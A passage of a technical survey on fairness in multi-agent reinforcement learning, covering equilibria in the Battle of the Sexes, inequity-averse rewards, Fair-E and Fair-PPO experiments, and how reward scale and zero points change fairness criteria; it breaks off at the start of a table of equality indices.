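# Fairness in multi-agent reinforcement learning: defining it, training for it and checking it

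## Games, joint policies and what a learned solution is

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its uses include warehouse robots, self-driving vehicles, automated trading and traffic signals. When the agents have different goals, training determines how much each agent gets as well as how it behaves. Fairness in this field concerns how those amounts compare. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides the concepts for stating such comparisons exactly.

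### From one learner to several

In single-agent reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is a table or neural network that assigns a probability to every action in every state. A learning algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the policy, aiming to maximise the *return*, the total reward over an episode. Usually the reward at step t is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards matter less. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, point out that this scheme needs extending when several agents learn together, because the group's success no longer reduces to maximising one agent's return and the result of any action depends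 on what the others do.

The standard model for several agents is the *Markov game*, or stochastic game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, build it from these parts:

- a finite set of agents, 1 to n;
- a set of states s, with a probability distribution over the starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
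- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for the next state, which depend only on the current state and joint action;
- a separate reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′) for each agent i.

*VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images and text, includes a small game in which a red player and a blue player move on a five-by-five grid that holds a red block and a blue block. If both go to the red block, the red player earns 2 points and the blue player earns 1. If both go to the blue block, the amounts swap. If they go to different blocks, neither earns anything. The state is the positions of the players and blocks, and a joint action is a pair of moves, one from each player.

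A *matrix game* is such a game with only two agents, one state and one step, so its rewards fit in a small table. Most of the concepts below are easiest to see in matrix games.

How much scope a game leaves for questions of fairness depends on how the agents' reward functions are related. In a common-reward game, every agent receives the same reward, so there is nothing to divide unevenly. In a two-agent zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Most questions of fairness arise in general-sum games, which put no restriction on the rewards, so agents can gain together and still disagree about the split.

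Agents often see only part of the state. A robot has a limited field of view, and a card player does not see the other hands. Under such *partial observability*, each agent receives an observation that depends on the state and the last joint action, and it chooses its actions based on the history of its observations. Under *incomplete information*, the agents do not know the game itself, for instance what the others' rewards are. Game theorists commonly assume that every player knows all of the rules and rewards. Albrecht and colleagues note that in multi-agent learning, agents are usually assumed to know almost none of this, and an agent may learn about its own reward function only from the rewards it receives.

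### Joint policies and return vectors

A *joint policy* π = (π₁, …, πₙ) is one policy per agent, taken together. It turns the game into a random process, in which each agent has an expected return

Uᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + … ],

where rᵢ(t) is agent i's reward at step t. The average runs over everything random: the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the agents' own random choices. In a one-step matrix game the expected return is simply the expected reward. Listing the numbers for all agents gives the *return vector* (U₁(π), …, Uₙ(π)).

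A *learned solution* is the joint policy at the end of one training run, whether or not that policy is good. Two runs of the same algorithm on the same game can produce different solutions. We assess each solution by its return vector and by whether any agent would gain by changing its own policy.

Normally each agent draws its action independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. If the policies also depend on a shared random signal, the agents' actions can be correlated. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares the first case to n calls to a random number generator and the second to a single call.

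### Stability and efficiency

Write π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except agent i, and hold them fixed. A *best response* for agent i is any policy that gives it the highest expected return against them:

BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max over πᵢ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

A joint policy is a *Nash equilibrium* if every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so that no agent gains by changing its own policy alone:

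Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π), for every agent i and every alternative πᵢ′.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite one-shot game has at least one Nash equilibrium, possibly with randomised policies. Fink proved the matching result for finite discounted Markov games in 1964, as cited in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026). A joint policy can be tested by holding all policies but one fixed, searching for a better policy for the remaining agent, and repeating this for each agent. If any search succeeds, the joint policy is not an equilibrium.

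Stability of this kind does not guarantee a good result. In the textbook's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents who cooperate get −1 each and two who defect get −3 each. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −5. Defecting earns an agent a higher reward whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both agents would prefer mutual cooperation.

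The *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, allows for a shared signal. For a matrix game, suppose a mediator draws a joint action a from a distribution σ that all agents know, and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by departing from its recommendation:

Σₐ σ(a) Rᵢ(ξᵢ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) ≤ Σₐ σ(a) Rᵢ(a), for every agent i and every rule ξᵢ that replaces recommended actions with others.

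Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the draws are independent. In a weaker version, the coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent must decide whether to depart before it hears the recommendation. Garrido-Merchán stresses that under many common learning rules, the long-run frequencies of joint actions converge to this weaker version. No comparable guarantee covers Nash equilibria in general, so it is unsafe to assume, without running the test, that a trained joint policy is a Nash equilibrium.

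Efficiency is separate from stability. One joint policy Pareto-dominates another if it gives every agent at least as much and some agent more. A joint policy is *Pareto-optimal*, or efficient, if no available joint policy dominates it. *Total welfare* is the sum W(π) = U₁(π) + … + Uₙ(π). A joint policy that maximises total welfare is also efficient, since any joint policy that dominated it would have a larger sum, but an efficient joint policy need not maximise total welfare. In the textbook's version of Chicken, a game about two drivers on a collision course, the return vector (7, 2) is Pareto-optimal with a total of 9, while (6, 6) is also available and totals 12.

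### The Battle of the Sexes

Two people want to meet in one of two places, A or B. Agent 1 prefers A and agent 2 prefers B, but each would rather meet in the wrong place than not meet. Albrecht and colleagues give the game these rewards, with agent 1's first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 goes to A | Agent 2 goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes to A** | 10, 7 | 2, 2 |
| **Agent 1 goes to B** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

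Both meetings are Nash equilibria. If one agent switches alone from (A,A), agent 1 would fall from 10 to 0 or agent 2 from 7 to 2. From (B,B), agent 1 would fall from 7 to 2 or agent 2 from 10 to 0. The cells where the agents don't meet are not equilibria, because agent 1 can raise its reward by switching, from 2 to 7 at (A,B) and from 0 to 10 at (B,A).

In a third equilibrium, agent 1 chooses A with probability p and agent 2 chooses A with probability q. An agent randomises in equilibrium only if both of its actions have the same expected reward. For agent 1, A gives 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q and B gives 7(1 − q). These are equal when 15q = 5, so q = 1/3. For agent 2, A gives 7p and B gives 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p. These are equal when 15p = 10, so p = 2/3. Each agent's expected reward is then 14/3, or about 4.67.

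That outcome is perfectly even, but the agents miss each other with probability 2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 5/9, so both do worse than at either meeting, where the less fortunate agent gets 7.

### Several equilibria, and who gains from which

Games like this have several equilibria because the best action depends on what the other agent does. If everyone expects to meet at A, each agent does best by going there, and the same holds for B. Longer games tend to have many more equilibria because agents can base their actions on what has happened so far. Patient agents can sustain a wide range of ways to divide the payoff by threatening to punish deviation.

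Garrido-Merchán analyses a Battle of the Sexes with smaller payoffs, in which the favoured agent gets 2 at its preferred equilibrium and 0.67 at the mixed one. He concludes that "the algorithm converged to a Nash equilibrium" is not a claim about performance. It is not a claim about fairness either, since an agent's return at equilibrium in the table above can be 4.67, 7 or 10.

Which equilibrium agents reach in practice may have little to do with their merits. Shcherbinin and colleagues studied Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each settle for a safer, smaller catch. Keeping the rewards fixed, they started an ordinary policy-gradient method, which nudges each policy in the direction that raises its own return, from a grid of 21 × 21 initial policies. Only 27.0% of the starting points led to the cooperative equilibrium. The share rose to 42.6%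 with a method that also accounts for how an agent's behaviour shapes the others' learning. Both hunters prefer the same equilibrium, so reaching the worse one hurts both, but in the Battle of the Sexes, selecting one meeting over the other moves 3 units of reward from one agent to the other.

Which equilibrium players reach can also depend on whether one of them refuses to adapt. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, a 2026 study of simulated players, one type of agent held to its preferred option in a Battle of the Sexes. Against agents that learned, it got its preferred equilibrium every time, because the learners adapted to it. Adapting well can therefore leave a learner with the smaller share. When two agents of the stubborn type met, they failed to coordinate and both got 0.

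### Reaching the even split

An obvious compromise is to split the difference between the two meetings, for 8.5 each. Agents that choose independently in a single round cannot do it. The total would have to be 17, and only the cells (A,A) and (B,B) add up to 17; the others add up to 4 and 0. So the probability of missing each other would have to be zero:

p(1 − q) = 0 and (1 − p)q = 0.

The only solutions are p = q = 1 and p = q = 0, which are the two uneven meetings. Independent agents can get equal returns only when q = 1 − p, and each then receives 17p − 15p². This return is highest at p = 17/30, where each agent receives about 4.82, but this joint policy is not an equilibrium.

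A shared coin flip removes the obstacle. Both agents go to A on heads and to B on tails, so each expects (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5. This is also a correlated equilibrium, because an agent that sees heads knows the other is going to A and would lose by going to B, and the same reasoning applies to tails. If the agents play repeatedly, taking turns gives the same average without a coin over any even number of rounds. With discounting, the agent that gets its preferred place first keeps a slight advantage.

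The coin changes which outcomes are efficient as well as which are possible. Without it, (10, 7) and (7, 10) are the only Pareto-optimal return vectors in the one-shot game. Agent 1 can expect more than 7 only if p exceeds 7/10, and agent 2 only if p is below 3/8, so at least one of them always expects 7 or less. A coin with adjustable bias makes every point on the line between those vectors available. All of these points are efficient and have the same total of 17, so a reason to prefer 8.5 each to 10 and 7 has to come from a judgement about distribution, not from efficiency or total welfare.

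### Fairness as a property of the solution

One can make that judgement about the joint policy itself. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a fairness measure generally as a function φ that maps the agents' expected returns under a joint policy to a single number. Albrecht and colleagues use the product of the returns, known as Nash welfare, but other choices are possible. Under any such measure, two joint policies that give each agent the same expected return are equally fair, regardless of whether the agents are selfish or generous or which algorithm trained them.

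Maisonhaute and colleagues introduce fairness as a property that the equilibrium concepts leave out, and efficiency doesn't cover it either. In *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, DiGiovanni and Zell (2021) discuss an algorithm whose copies provably reach Pareto-efficient outcomes in most repeated games without knowing each other's rewards. They note as a limitation that these outcomes are not necessarily fair.

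A different tradition places fairness inside the agent, as a preference. Its starting point is evidence about people. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, argue from behavioural economics that humans are not purely self-interested, and that designers of systems which work with or for humans should take this into account. The best-known model is the inequity aversion of the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. As *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) sets it out for learning agents, with two agents the reward of agent i becomes

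rᵢ − α max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The weight α sets how much utility an agent loses for earning less than others, and β how much it loses for earning more. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (2024) notes that α may exceed 1, while the model assumes β is smaller than 1. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes inequity-averse agents as a baseline. These agents lose utility if others earned more or less than they did at the previous time step.

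Fair-minded agents do not guarantee a fair solution. In the Battle of the Sexes with α = 1 and β = 0.2, agent 1 values (A,A) at 9.4 and agent 2 values it at 4. Switching alone would leave them with 0 and 2 respectively, so this uneven meeting is still an equilibrium and still gives them 10 and 7. If α rises to 2, agent 2 values (A,A) at only 1 and prefers to switch to B and get 2. Agent 1 likewise prefers to leave (B,B). The only equilibrium left is (A,B), where each agent gets 2, which is equal but far less than either would get at either meeting. Two entirely selfish agents who flip a coin to choose between the meetings get 8.5 each on average.

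Other models of fair motives depend on more than amounts. *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (2024) describes reciprocity models, in which an agent assesses how kind another's action was, including the intention behind it, and reciprocates. A return vector does not record intentions, so judging solutions by returns alone gives a division the same score whether one agent extracted it by threats or both agreed to it freely. But it also lets us compare systems whose agents have quite different motives, or no real motives at all.

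### The order of decisions

Judging or building a fair system on this basis takes several decisions, and later ones depend on earlier ones.

1. Decide whose returns count and whether their numbers are comparable. The figures 10 and 7 say nothing about equality if one is in euros and the other in minutes saved.
2. Measure efficiency and evenness separately, then choose a criterion that ranks return vectors. The mixed equilibrium above would look excellent to anyone who measured evenness alone.
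3. Ask whether self-interested agents would keep to the outcome that the criterion favours.
4. Fix the time span. Taking turns is even over two rounds and uneven over one.
5. Train, either by giving the agents a common objective that includes fairness or by changing the rewards that each of them pursues.
6. Check the trained joint policy with whatever information is available, which may not include the full state or the agents' true rewards.

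## Deciding whose returns are compared, and on what scale

A return vector has one entry per agent, but the agents are often not the parties whose interests matter. When traffic-light controllers are the agents, for example, it is the drivers who are harmed by queues. Even after a designer has chosen whose returns to compare, those returns depend on reward functions that people wrote, which may use different units and zero points. The choice of parties and the choice of scale can each change which outcome ranks highest.

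### Agents, users and groups

*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020) defines fairness over users instead of agents. A user can be a person or a group of people. The environment produces one reward per user at every step, and each agent observes only the rewards of its own users. The ordinary return vector is the special case in which each agent's only user is itself. The paper's examples include traffic lights, where performance means cars' waiting times, and internet congestion control, where it means users' throughput.

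Comparing returns between agents can give a different result from comparing them between people when agents serve unequal numbers of people. Suppose one traffic-light controller serves two drivers and another serves eight, and each controller collects a return of 40 that its drivers share equally. The controllers' returns are equal, but each driver gets 20 at the first junction and 5 at the second.

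A user may also depend on several agents. A hospital patient might need one agent to choose a ward, another to send an escort and a third to provide a doctor. Zimmer and colleagues leave this case to future work. The patient still has a well-defined expected return under the joint policy, so the outcome is no harder to judge, but training is harder because it is less clear which agent should change its behaviour when a patient does badly.

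Often the comparison is between groups, such as people with and without a disability. The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes work on robot assistants that compares how the robot treats people with and without a sensitive identity, for instance how likely it is to respond to them and whether it keeps a comfortable distance. Group comparisons usually rest on averages, which can hide differences within a group. A group whose members get 10 and 0 has the same average as one whose members get 5 and 5.

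### Teams that share one reward

Albrecht and colleagues conclude that measures of welfare and fairness add nothing useful in common-reward games, because both reach their maximum exactly when each agent's return does.

That is correct for returns, but one can instead look at what each team member achieves. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2022) does this in a game where three pursuers chase one evader. The team earns 50 points for a capture and loses 0.1 for every step without one. The evader always moves at speed 1.0. Over 125,000 training episodes, the pursuers' speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4, so a pursuer could catch the evader alone at first but not later. The researchers then tested the policies at fixed speeds, over 100 chases for each of five random seeds.

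In one condition, every pursuer received the team's reward. In the other, only the pursuer that made the capture was rewarded. Teams with a shared reward were much more effective, and they maintained their capture rate even when the pursuers' speed was reduced to 0.5, half the evader's. With individual rewards, performance dropped quickly as the pursuers' speed fell below 1.0. But in the successful teams, two pursuers herded the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. That role emerged in training rather than being assigned.

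Grupen and colleagues measure the imbalance with the mutual information I(R; Z) between the rewards R, which here record who made the capture, and a sensitive variable Z, the pursuer's identity. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. A team is exactly fair if I(R; Z) = 0. In practice, they compute the score from the gap in entropy, or unpredictability, between the observed captures and an even spread. If three pursuers each make a third of the captures, the gap is zero. If one makes 80% and the others 10% each, it is about 0.66 bits, and if one makes them all, it is about 1.58 bits.

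Their remedy, Fair-E, makes the joint policy *equivariant*:

π(σ·s) = σ·π(s), where σ is any rearrangement of the agents.

Giving all pursuers the same network parameters guarantees that if two of them swap places, they also swap actions. Grupen and colleagues prove that such a team is exactly fair, provided that its members are alike in everything that affects performance, such as speed, and that none systematically starts in a better position. In the experiments, Fair-E spread the captures almost evenly. But its capture rate fell steeply once the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9, much faster than the unconstrained team's, because pursuers with identical policies could not take on fixed roles.

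A softer version, Fair-ER, lets each pursuer keep its own parameters but adds a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the angle between pursuers' headings. Fairness then reduced performance little or not at all at speeds down to about 0.8. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, teams maintained their performance down to 0.7 by giving up a little fairness. At λ = 1.0 they did worse than under Fair-E. The fairness score needs to be read alongside the capture rate, because the unconstrained team also scored as fairer at low speeds, but only because it caught the evader less often and its members shared in the failure.

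Grupen and colleagues infer that fairness greatly reduces the team's performance when the task is hard for the team. They measured the performance lost by making pursuers behave alike, but there are other ways to even out captures. For example, the team could draw lots before each chase to assign roles. If the pursuers are identical, this would equalise their expected captures without changing the capture rate. This is the same remedy as the coin flip in the Battle of the Sexes, and it needs the same kind of shared signal.

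Whether an uneven count of captures is unfair depends on how a capture affects the pursuer that makes it. If captures earn credit, the two herders lose out, but if captures cause wear and tear, the capturer does. When the burden is what matters, a designer can measure workload instead of captures and limit it during training.

### Comparing groups with Fair-PPO

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, borrow three measures from research on bias in automated decisions. All three start from a *sensitive attribute*, a characteristic that should not affect an agent's expected return. An expanded version that La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues published in 2026 under the same title defines them as follows:

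- *Demographic parity* holds if agents with and without the attribute have the same average expected return. The disparity is the absolute difference between the two averages.
- *Conditional statistical parity* applies the same test within subgroups that share some legitimate attribute, such as a patient's medical priority.
- *Counterfactual fairness* holds if every agent's expected return would stay the same in a system where all agents had the opposite value of the attribute.

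Their method, Fair-PPO, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy. Fair-PPO subtracts a penalty from the usual objective. For demographic parity the penalty is

α |Ḡ₁ − Ḡ₀| + β |V̄₁ − V̄₀|.

Ḡ₁ and Ḡ₀ are the last episode's average returns for the groups with and without the attribute, and V̄₁ and V̄₀ are the average returns that the agents' value estimates predict for those groups from the current state. The weights α and β control how much past and expected future gaps between the groups count. Setting both to zero gives ordinary PPO.

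The 2025 experiments used a game in which agents plant, ripen and eat berries. Half of the agents could move every turn and half only every other turn, and slow movement was the sensitive attribute. Some settings of Fair-PPO cut the demographic disparity by 50–60% compared with PPO. The setting with the lowest disparity also cut the faster agents' rewards by 56% and the slower agents' rewards by 53%. La Malfa and colleagues emphasise that the two groups gave up similar shares of their rewards, but it is hard to count this as a gain for the slower agents. Cutting everyone's rewards by the same percentage also shrinks the absolute gap by that percentage, so a reduction of this size need not reflect any change in how the agents divide the berries.

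Counterfactual fairness was harder to improve, and only high values of α and β helped. The researchers tested it by pairing episodes in which no agent was impaired with episodes in which all were. They suggest that learning is difficult here because the two groups being compared never appear in the same episode.

In the 2026 version, the learning agents are separate from the patients, whose rewards the penalty uses. Three agents run a simulated hospital. One sends patients to wards, one assigns escorts to patients who need help moving, and one moves doctors between wards. The sensitive attribute is a patient's physical impairment, and 300 patients arrive each simulated day. The comparison included two earlier methods. SOTO, by Zimmer and colleagues, optimises a welfare function, and in FEN each agent switches between an efficient sub-policy and fairer ones.

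| Method | Patients treated per day | Demographic disparity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO (α = 0.5, β = 0.25) | 68.69 | 5.31 |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 |

Fair-PPO reached the smallest gap, 22% below PPO's, while treating 35% fewer patients. SOTO's gap was a third larger than PPO's, but it treated more than twice as many patients. Readers need each group's average as well as the gap to judge which hospital an impaired patient should prefer.

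The results for conditional parity were mixed. In the setting with the fewest disparities overall, the gap fell from 8.10 to 7.44 among low-priority patients but rose from 5.30 to 5.39 among medium-priority patients. Ordinary PPO treated about 64 patients a day in this comparison and 106 in the other, though it had no fairness penalty in either. This suggests that results vary widely between runs, so differences this small are weak evidence of an effect.

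### What the numbers allow one to compare

Comparing returns assumes that a point is worth the same to every agent. That is plausible if two robots have the same reward function and it counts parcels delivered, but less plausible if two companies each wrote a reward function for their own robot. Designers also adjust rewards to make training work. A bonus for moving in the right direction adds to a robot's return without benefiting anyone, and training code often rescales rewards to keep learning stable. An evaluator should at least remove these adjustments before comparing returns.

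Multiplying an agent's return by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change the agent's best responses, the game's equilibria or its efficient outcomes. Observing the agents' behaviour therefore cannot show whether 10 points for one agent are worth more than 7 points for another.

Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, arrange the possibilities into ordered levels of *comparability*. This idea comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual interests into a collective decision. Each level specifies which changes to the numbers should not affect which outcome is chosen. They apply the levels to costs, to choose among equilibria of games with shared resource limits, but the same transformations apply to returns. In the table, a and aᵢ are positive, and the index i marks constants that may differ between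 agents.

| Level | Changes that should not matter | What one can compare | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-comparability | Uᵢ → aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ | Nothing between agents | Product of gains over a disagreement point |
| Unit comparability | Uᵢ → aUᵢ + bᵢ | One agent's gain with another's loss | Sum of returns |
| Full comparability | Uᵢ → aUᵢ + b | Gains, losses and who has less | Maximin, which maximises the lowest return |

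Fewer changes are harmless further down the table, so the numbers must contain more information. A criterion that suits one level also works at the levels below it. For instance, the sum needs only comparable units, so it remains usable under full comparability. Maximin, however, makes no sense if only units are comparable, because adding a different offset to each agent's returns can change who is worst off.

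Hall and colleagues also place two other common measures under full comparability. Alpha-fairness is a family of criteria with an adjustable aversion to inequality, and Jain's index measures evenness. Both need a shared zero, which the table's last row does not provide. For example, alpha-fairness with α = 1 ranks outcomes by the product of their returns, so it puts (2, 6) above (1, 9), since 12 is more than 9. If everyone receives 10 extra points, the products become 12 × 16 = 192 and 11 × 19 = 209, and the ranking reverses.

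### Tripling one agent's rewards

The Battle of the Sexes shows how much can depend on the scale. If a biased coin sends both agents to A with probability p and to B otherwise, agent 1 expects 7 + 3p and agent 2 expects 10 − 3p. The sum is 17 for every p, so maximising it does not determine p. Maximin and maximising the product both give p = 1/2, where each agent expects 8.5.

Now multiply all of agent 1's rewards by 3. The meetings are worth (30, 7) at A and (21, 10) at B, and a mixture gives

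U₁ = 21 + 9p and U₂ = 10 − 3p.

The sum is 31 + 6p, which is highest at p = 1, so both agents should always go to A. Agent 2 now has the lower return at every p, so maximin is achieved by making 10 − 3p as large as possible, which happens at p = 0, when both always go to B. The product is 3(7 + 3p)(10 − 3p). The factor of 3 does not affect where the maximum lies, so the best mixture is still p = 1/2, with returns of 25.5 and 8.5.

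| Criterion | Original rewards | Agent 1's rewards tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | All mixtures tie at 17 | Always A: (30, 7) |
| Maximin | Even mixture: (8.5, 8.5) | Always B: (21, 10) |
| Product | Even mixture: (8.5, 8.5) | Even mixture: (25.5, 8.5) |

Which response is right depends on where the factor of 3 came from. If someone just switched agent 1's rewards to a smaller unit, only the product avoids a mistake. If both agents' rewards are in euros and agent 1 really earns three times as much, the difference is relevant to the choice. The sum takes it into account by favouring the place where the pair earns more in total, and maximin by favouring the poorer agent. The product does not, so agent 2 gets 8.5 when it could have had 10.

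Hall and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation in which two electric cars share a limited supply of charge. When they tripled the first car's cost, the product-based choice stayed the same, but maximin gave that car as much charge as the set of equilibria allowed. Maximin favours an agent whose costs are scaled up because that agent looks worse off, whereas scaling up an agent's rewards has the opposite effect.

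This lets agents or their owners manipulate the result when they report their own rewards. In the example, agent 1 would gain by exaggerating its rewards under the sum and understating them under maximin. Hall and colleagues advise choosing the criterion according to which information is credible. They regard maximin as a compelling choice where the numbers are meaningful and trustworthy, and they do not recommend always assuming as little comparability as possible.

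### The zero point

Multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy maximizes the product, but adding a constant can. Adding 10 to each of agent 1's rewards in the original Battle of the Sexes changes only the zero point of that agent's scale. The product becomes (17 + 3p)(10 − 3p), which is highest at p = 0, so maximizing it now requires the agents to always meet at B.

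Zero and negative returns also cause problems for the product of returns. Albrecht and colleagues point out that if one agent's return is 0, the product is 0 whatever the others get, and that (−0.1, −100, 100) scores higher than (−0.1, 1, 1) because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −3, so the product is higher for mutual defection (9 against 1) even though defection is worse for both.

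The solution is to count gains from a *disagreement point* d = (d₁, …, dₙ), which is what each agent would get without cooperation. One then maximises

(U₁ − d₁) × … × (Uₙ − dₙ),

considering only outcomes in which no agent falls below its dᵢ. If an offset enters an agent's returns, it enters dᵢ too and cancels out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, taking mutual defection as the disagreement point gives cooperation a product of 2 × 2 = 4 and defection a product of 0, which is the sensible order. In the charging simulation, Hall and colleagues use the outcome in which neither car charges.

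Often there is no such obvious choice, and the candidates lead to different results. In the Battle of the Sexes, every coin-flip mixture has a total return of 17, so the product of the two agents' gains is highest when the gains are equal, as long as both returns stay between 7 and 10.

One candidate is the *security value*, the most that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Agent 1 can guarantee 14/3, or about 4.67, by going to A with probability 7/15. Agent 2 can guarantee the same amount, so each ends up with 8.5. Using the security value gives a larger share to an agent that does better on its own. If agent 1 got 6 instead of 2 when each agent goes to its own favourite place, its security value would rise to about 6.36, and the split would shift to about 9.35 for agent 1 and 7.65 for agent 2, even though the value of meeting would be unchanged. Whether a better fallback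 should earn an agent a larger share is open to dispute. Giving it one matches how bargaining tends to go, but also adds to an advantage the agent already has.

Another is what the agents achieve through *independent learning*, in which each is trained on its own reward with no fairness term. Its advantage is that it can be measured. Suppose half of the runs end with both agents at A and half with each at its own favourite place. The average is then (6, 4.5), and equal gains from there give 9.25 to agent 1 and 7.75 to agent 2. A different algorithm or set of starting policies could change the average, and therefore the "fair" split. An agent that does not adapt could also shift the average in its own favour.

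The *status quo* is the natural choice of disagreement point when a new system replaces one that people already rely on, since it ensures that nobody loses from the change. But if the pair currently always meets at A, the disagreement point is (10, 7), and every other mixture makes agent 1 worse off, so the only admissible outcome is to keep meeting at A. An evaluator who suspects that the current division is unfair should not use it as the disagreement point.

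### Dividing by each agent's potential

Another way to put returns on a common scale is to divide each agent's return by its potential, such as the highest return it could get in any available outcome. In the game with tripled rewards, the potentials are 30 and 10. The even mixture then gives both agents 85% of their potential, and maximin applied to these percentages selects it. Division removes differences in units but not in where zero is set, so one has to subtract a disagreement point first if the zeros are arbitrary.

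Dividing by potential also removes real differences, because it treats whatever limits an agent as a legitimate reason for it to get less. Suppose a fast robot could deliver 20 parcels an hour and a slow one 10, and they deliver 16 and 8. Both reach 80% of their potential, but if each parcel earns the robot's owner the same fee, one owner makes twice as much as the other. That may be acceptable if the slow robot's owner chose a cheaper machine. It is harder to defend if the robots carry goods for two villages and the slow one is limited by its village's worse roads.

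The experiments with pursuers and berry-pickers reflect opposite views on whether speed should affect an agent's results. Grupen and colleagues class maximum speed as a non-sensitive variable, one that may properly affect what a team member achieves. La Malfa and colleagues treat slow movement as an impairment that should not lower an agent's expected return. Dividing returns by potential would fit the first view, but in the berry game it could hide much of the disparity that Fair-PPO is supposed to reduce. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) addresses the related problem of inequality-averse agents in asymmetric circumstances.

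Hall and colleagues raise similar questions about electric cars. They ask whether less efficient cars should get more of the supply, and whether a car that arrives with an emptier battery should have priority. A rule that compares costs may give more to a less efficient car because it needs more charge to cover the same distance. The designer can build in either answer to each question by choosing what the cost function includes and what to divide it by.

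## Measuring efficiency and equity separately

Once a designer has decided whose returns to compare and on what scale, they need two numbers to describe a return vector, one for how much the agents get and one for how evenly they share it. They need both because a change in training can improve one and worsen the other.

### Three conditions on a fairness score

Zimmer and colleagues define fairness using three conditions on a function φ that scores each return vector u, with higher scores for better results.

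- *Impartiality*: φ(u) stays the same if the entries of u change places. So (10, 7) and (7, 10) score the same, and it does not matter which agent gets the larger return.
- *Efficiency*: φ(u) > φ(v) whenever u Pareto-dominates v. In the Battle of the Sexes, (7, 10) must score higher than the mixed equilibrium, where each agent gets 14/3.
- *The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle*: if uⱼ − uᵢ > ε > 0, then moving ε from agent j to agent i must raise the score. Moving 1 unit from agent 1 to agent 2 turns (10, 7) into (9, 8), which must score higher.

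The transfer has to be smaller than the gap because moving all 3 units would turn (10, 7) into (7, 10), which counts as no change under impartiality. Changing the bias of the coin in the Battle of the Sexes makes such transfers. Each time the probability of meeting at A falls by 1/3, agent 1's expected return falls by 1 and agent 2's rises by 1.

Two of the conditions are open to objection. Impartiality assumes that everyone has an equal claim, and Zimmer and colleagues treat all users as identical. Efficiency requires (20, 7) to score higher than (7, 7), although agent 2 gains nothing and the gap grows from 0 to 13. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself may reject the efficiency condition. Zimmer and colleagues reply that it would be unfair to withhold a gain that leaves nobody worse off. They add that without this condition, giving every user nothing would be as good as giving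 every user 100.

Together the conditions rank more pairs of outcomes than any of them does alone. For example, neither (7, 10) nor (9, 7) dominates the other, but impartiality makes (7, 10) as good as (10, 7), which dominates (9, 7). For two agents, u ranks above v if its lower return and its total are both at least as high as v's and at least one is strictly higher. This is because v can be turned into u, possibly with the agents swapped, by raising the larger return until the totals match and then moving reward from the better-off agent to the worse-off one until the lower returns match. The first step is an improvement by efficiency, and the second by the transfer principle.

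The conditions do not rank two outcomes if one has the higher total and the other has the higher minimum. For example, (10, 7) has a total of 17 and (8.4, 8.4) has a total of 16.8, but the worse-off agent gets 7 in the first and 8.4 in the second. Efficiency and equity conflict here, so choosing between the outcomes requires a welfare function that specifies how much of one to trade for the other.

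### Four indices of equality

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, distinguish two ways to account for equity. One is to include it in a welfare function. The other is to measure it separately, with an index of how spread out the returns are, and weigh that index against total utility. Four indices are common. In the formulas, n is the number of agents, ū is their mean return and s is the standard deviation of the returns.

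| Index | Formula | Equal returns | (10, 7) | (17, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
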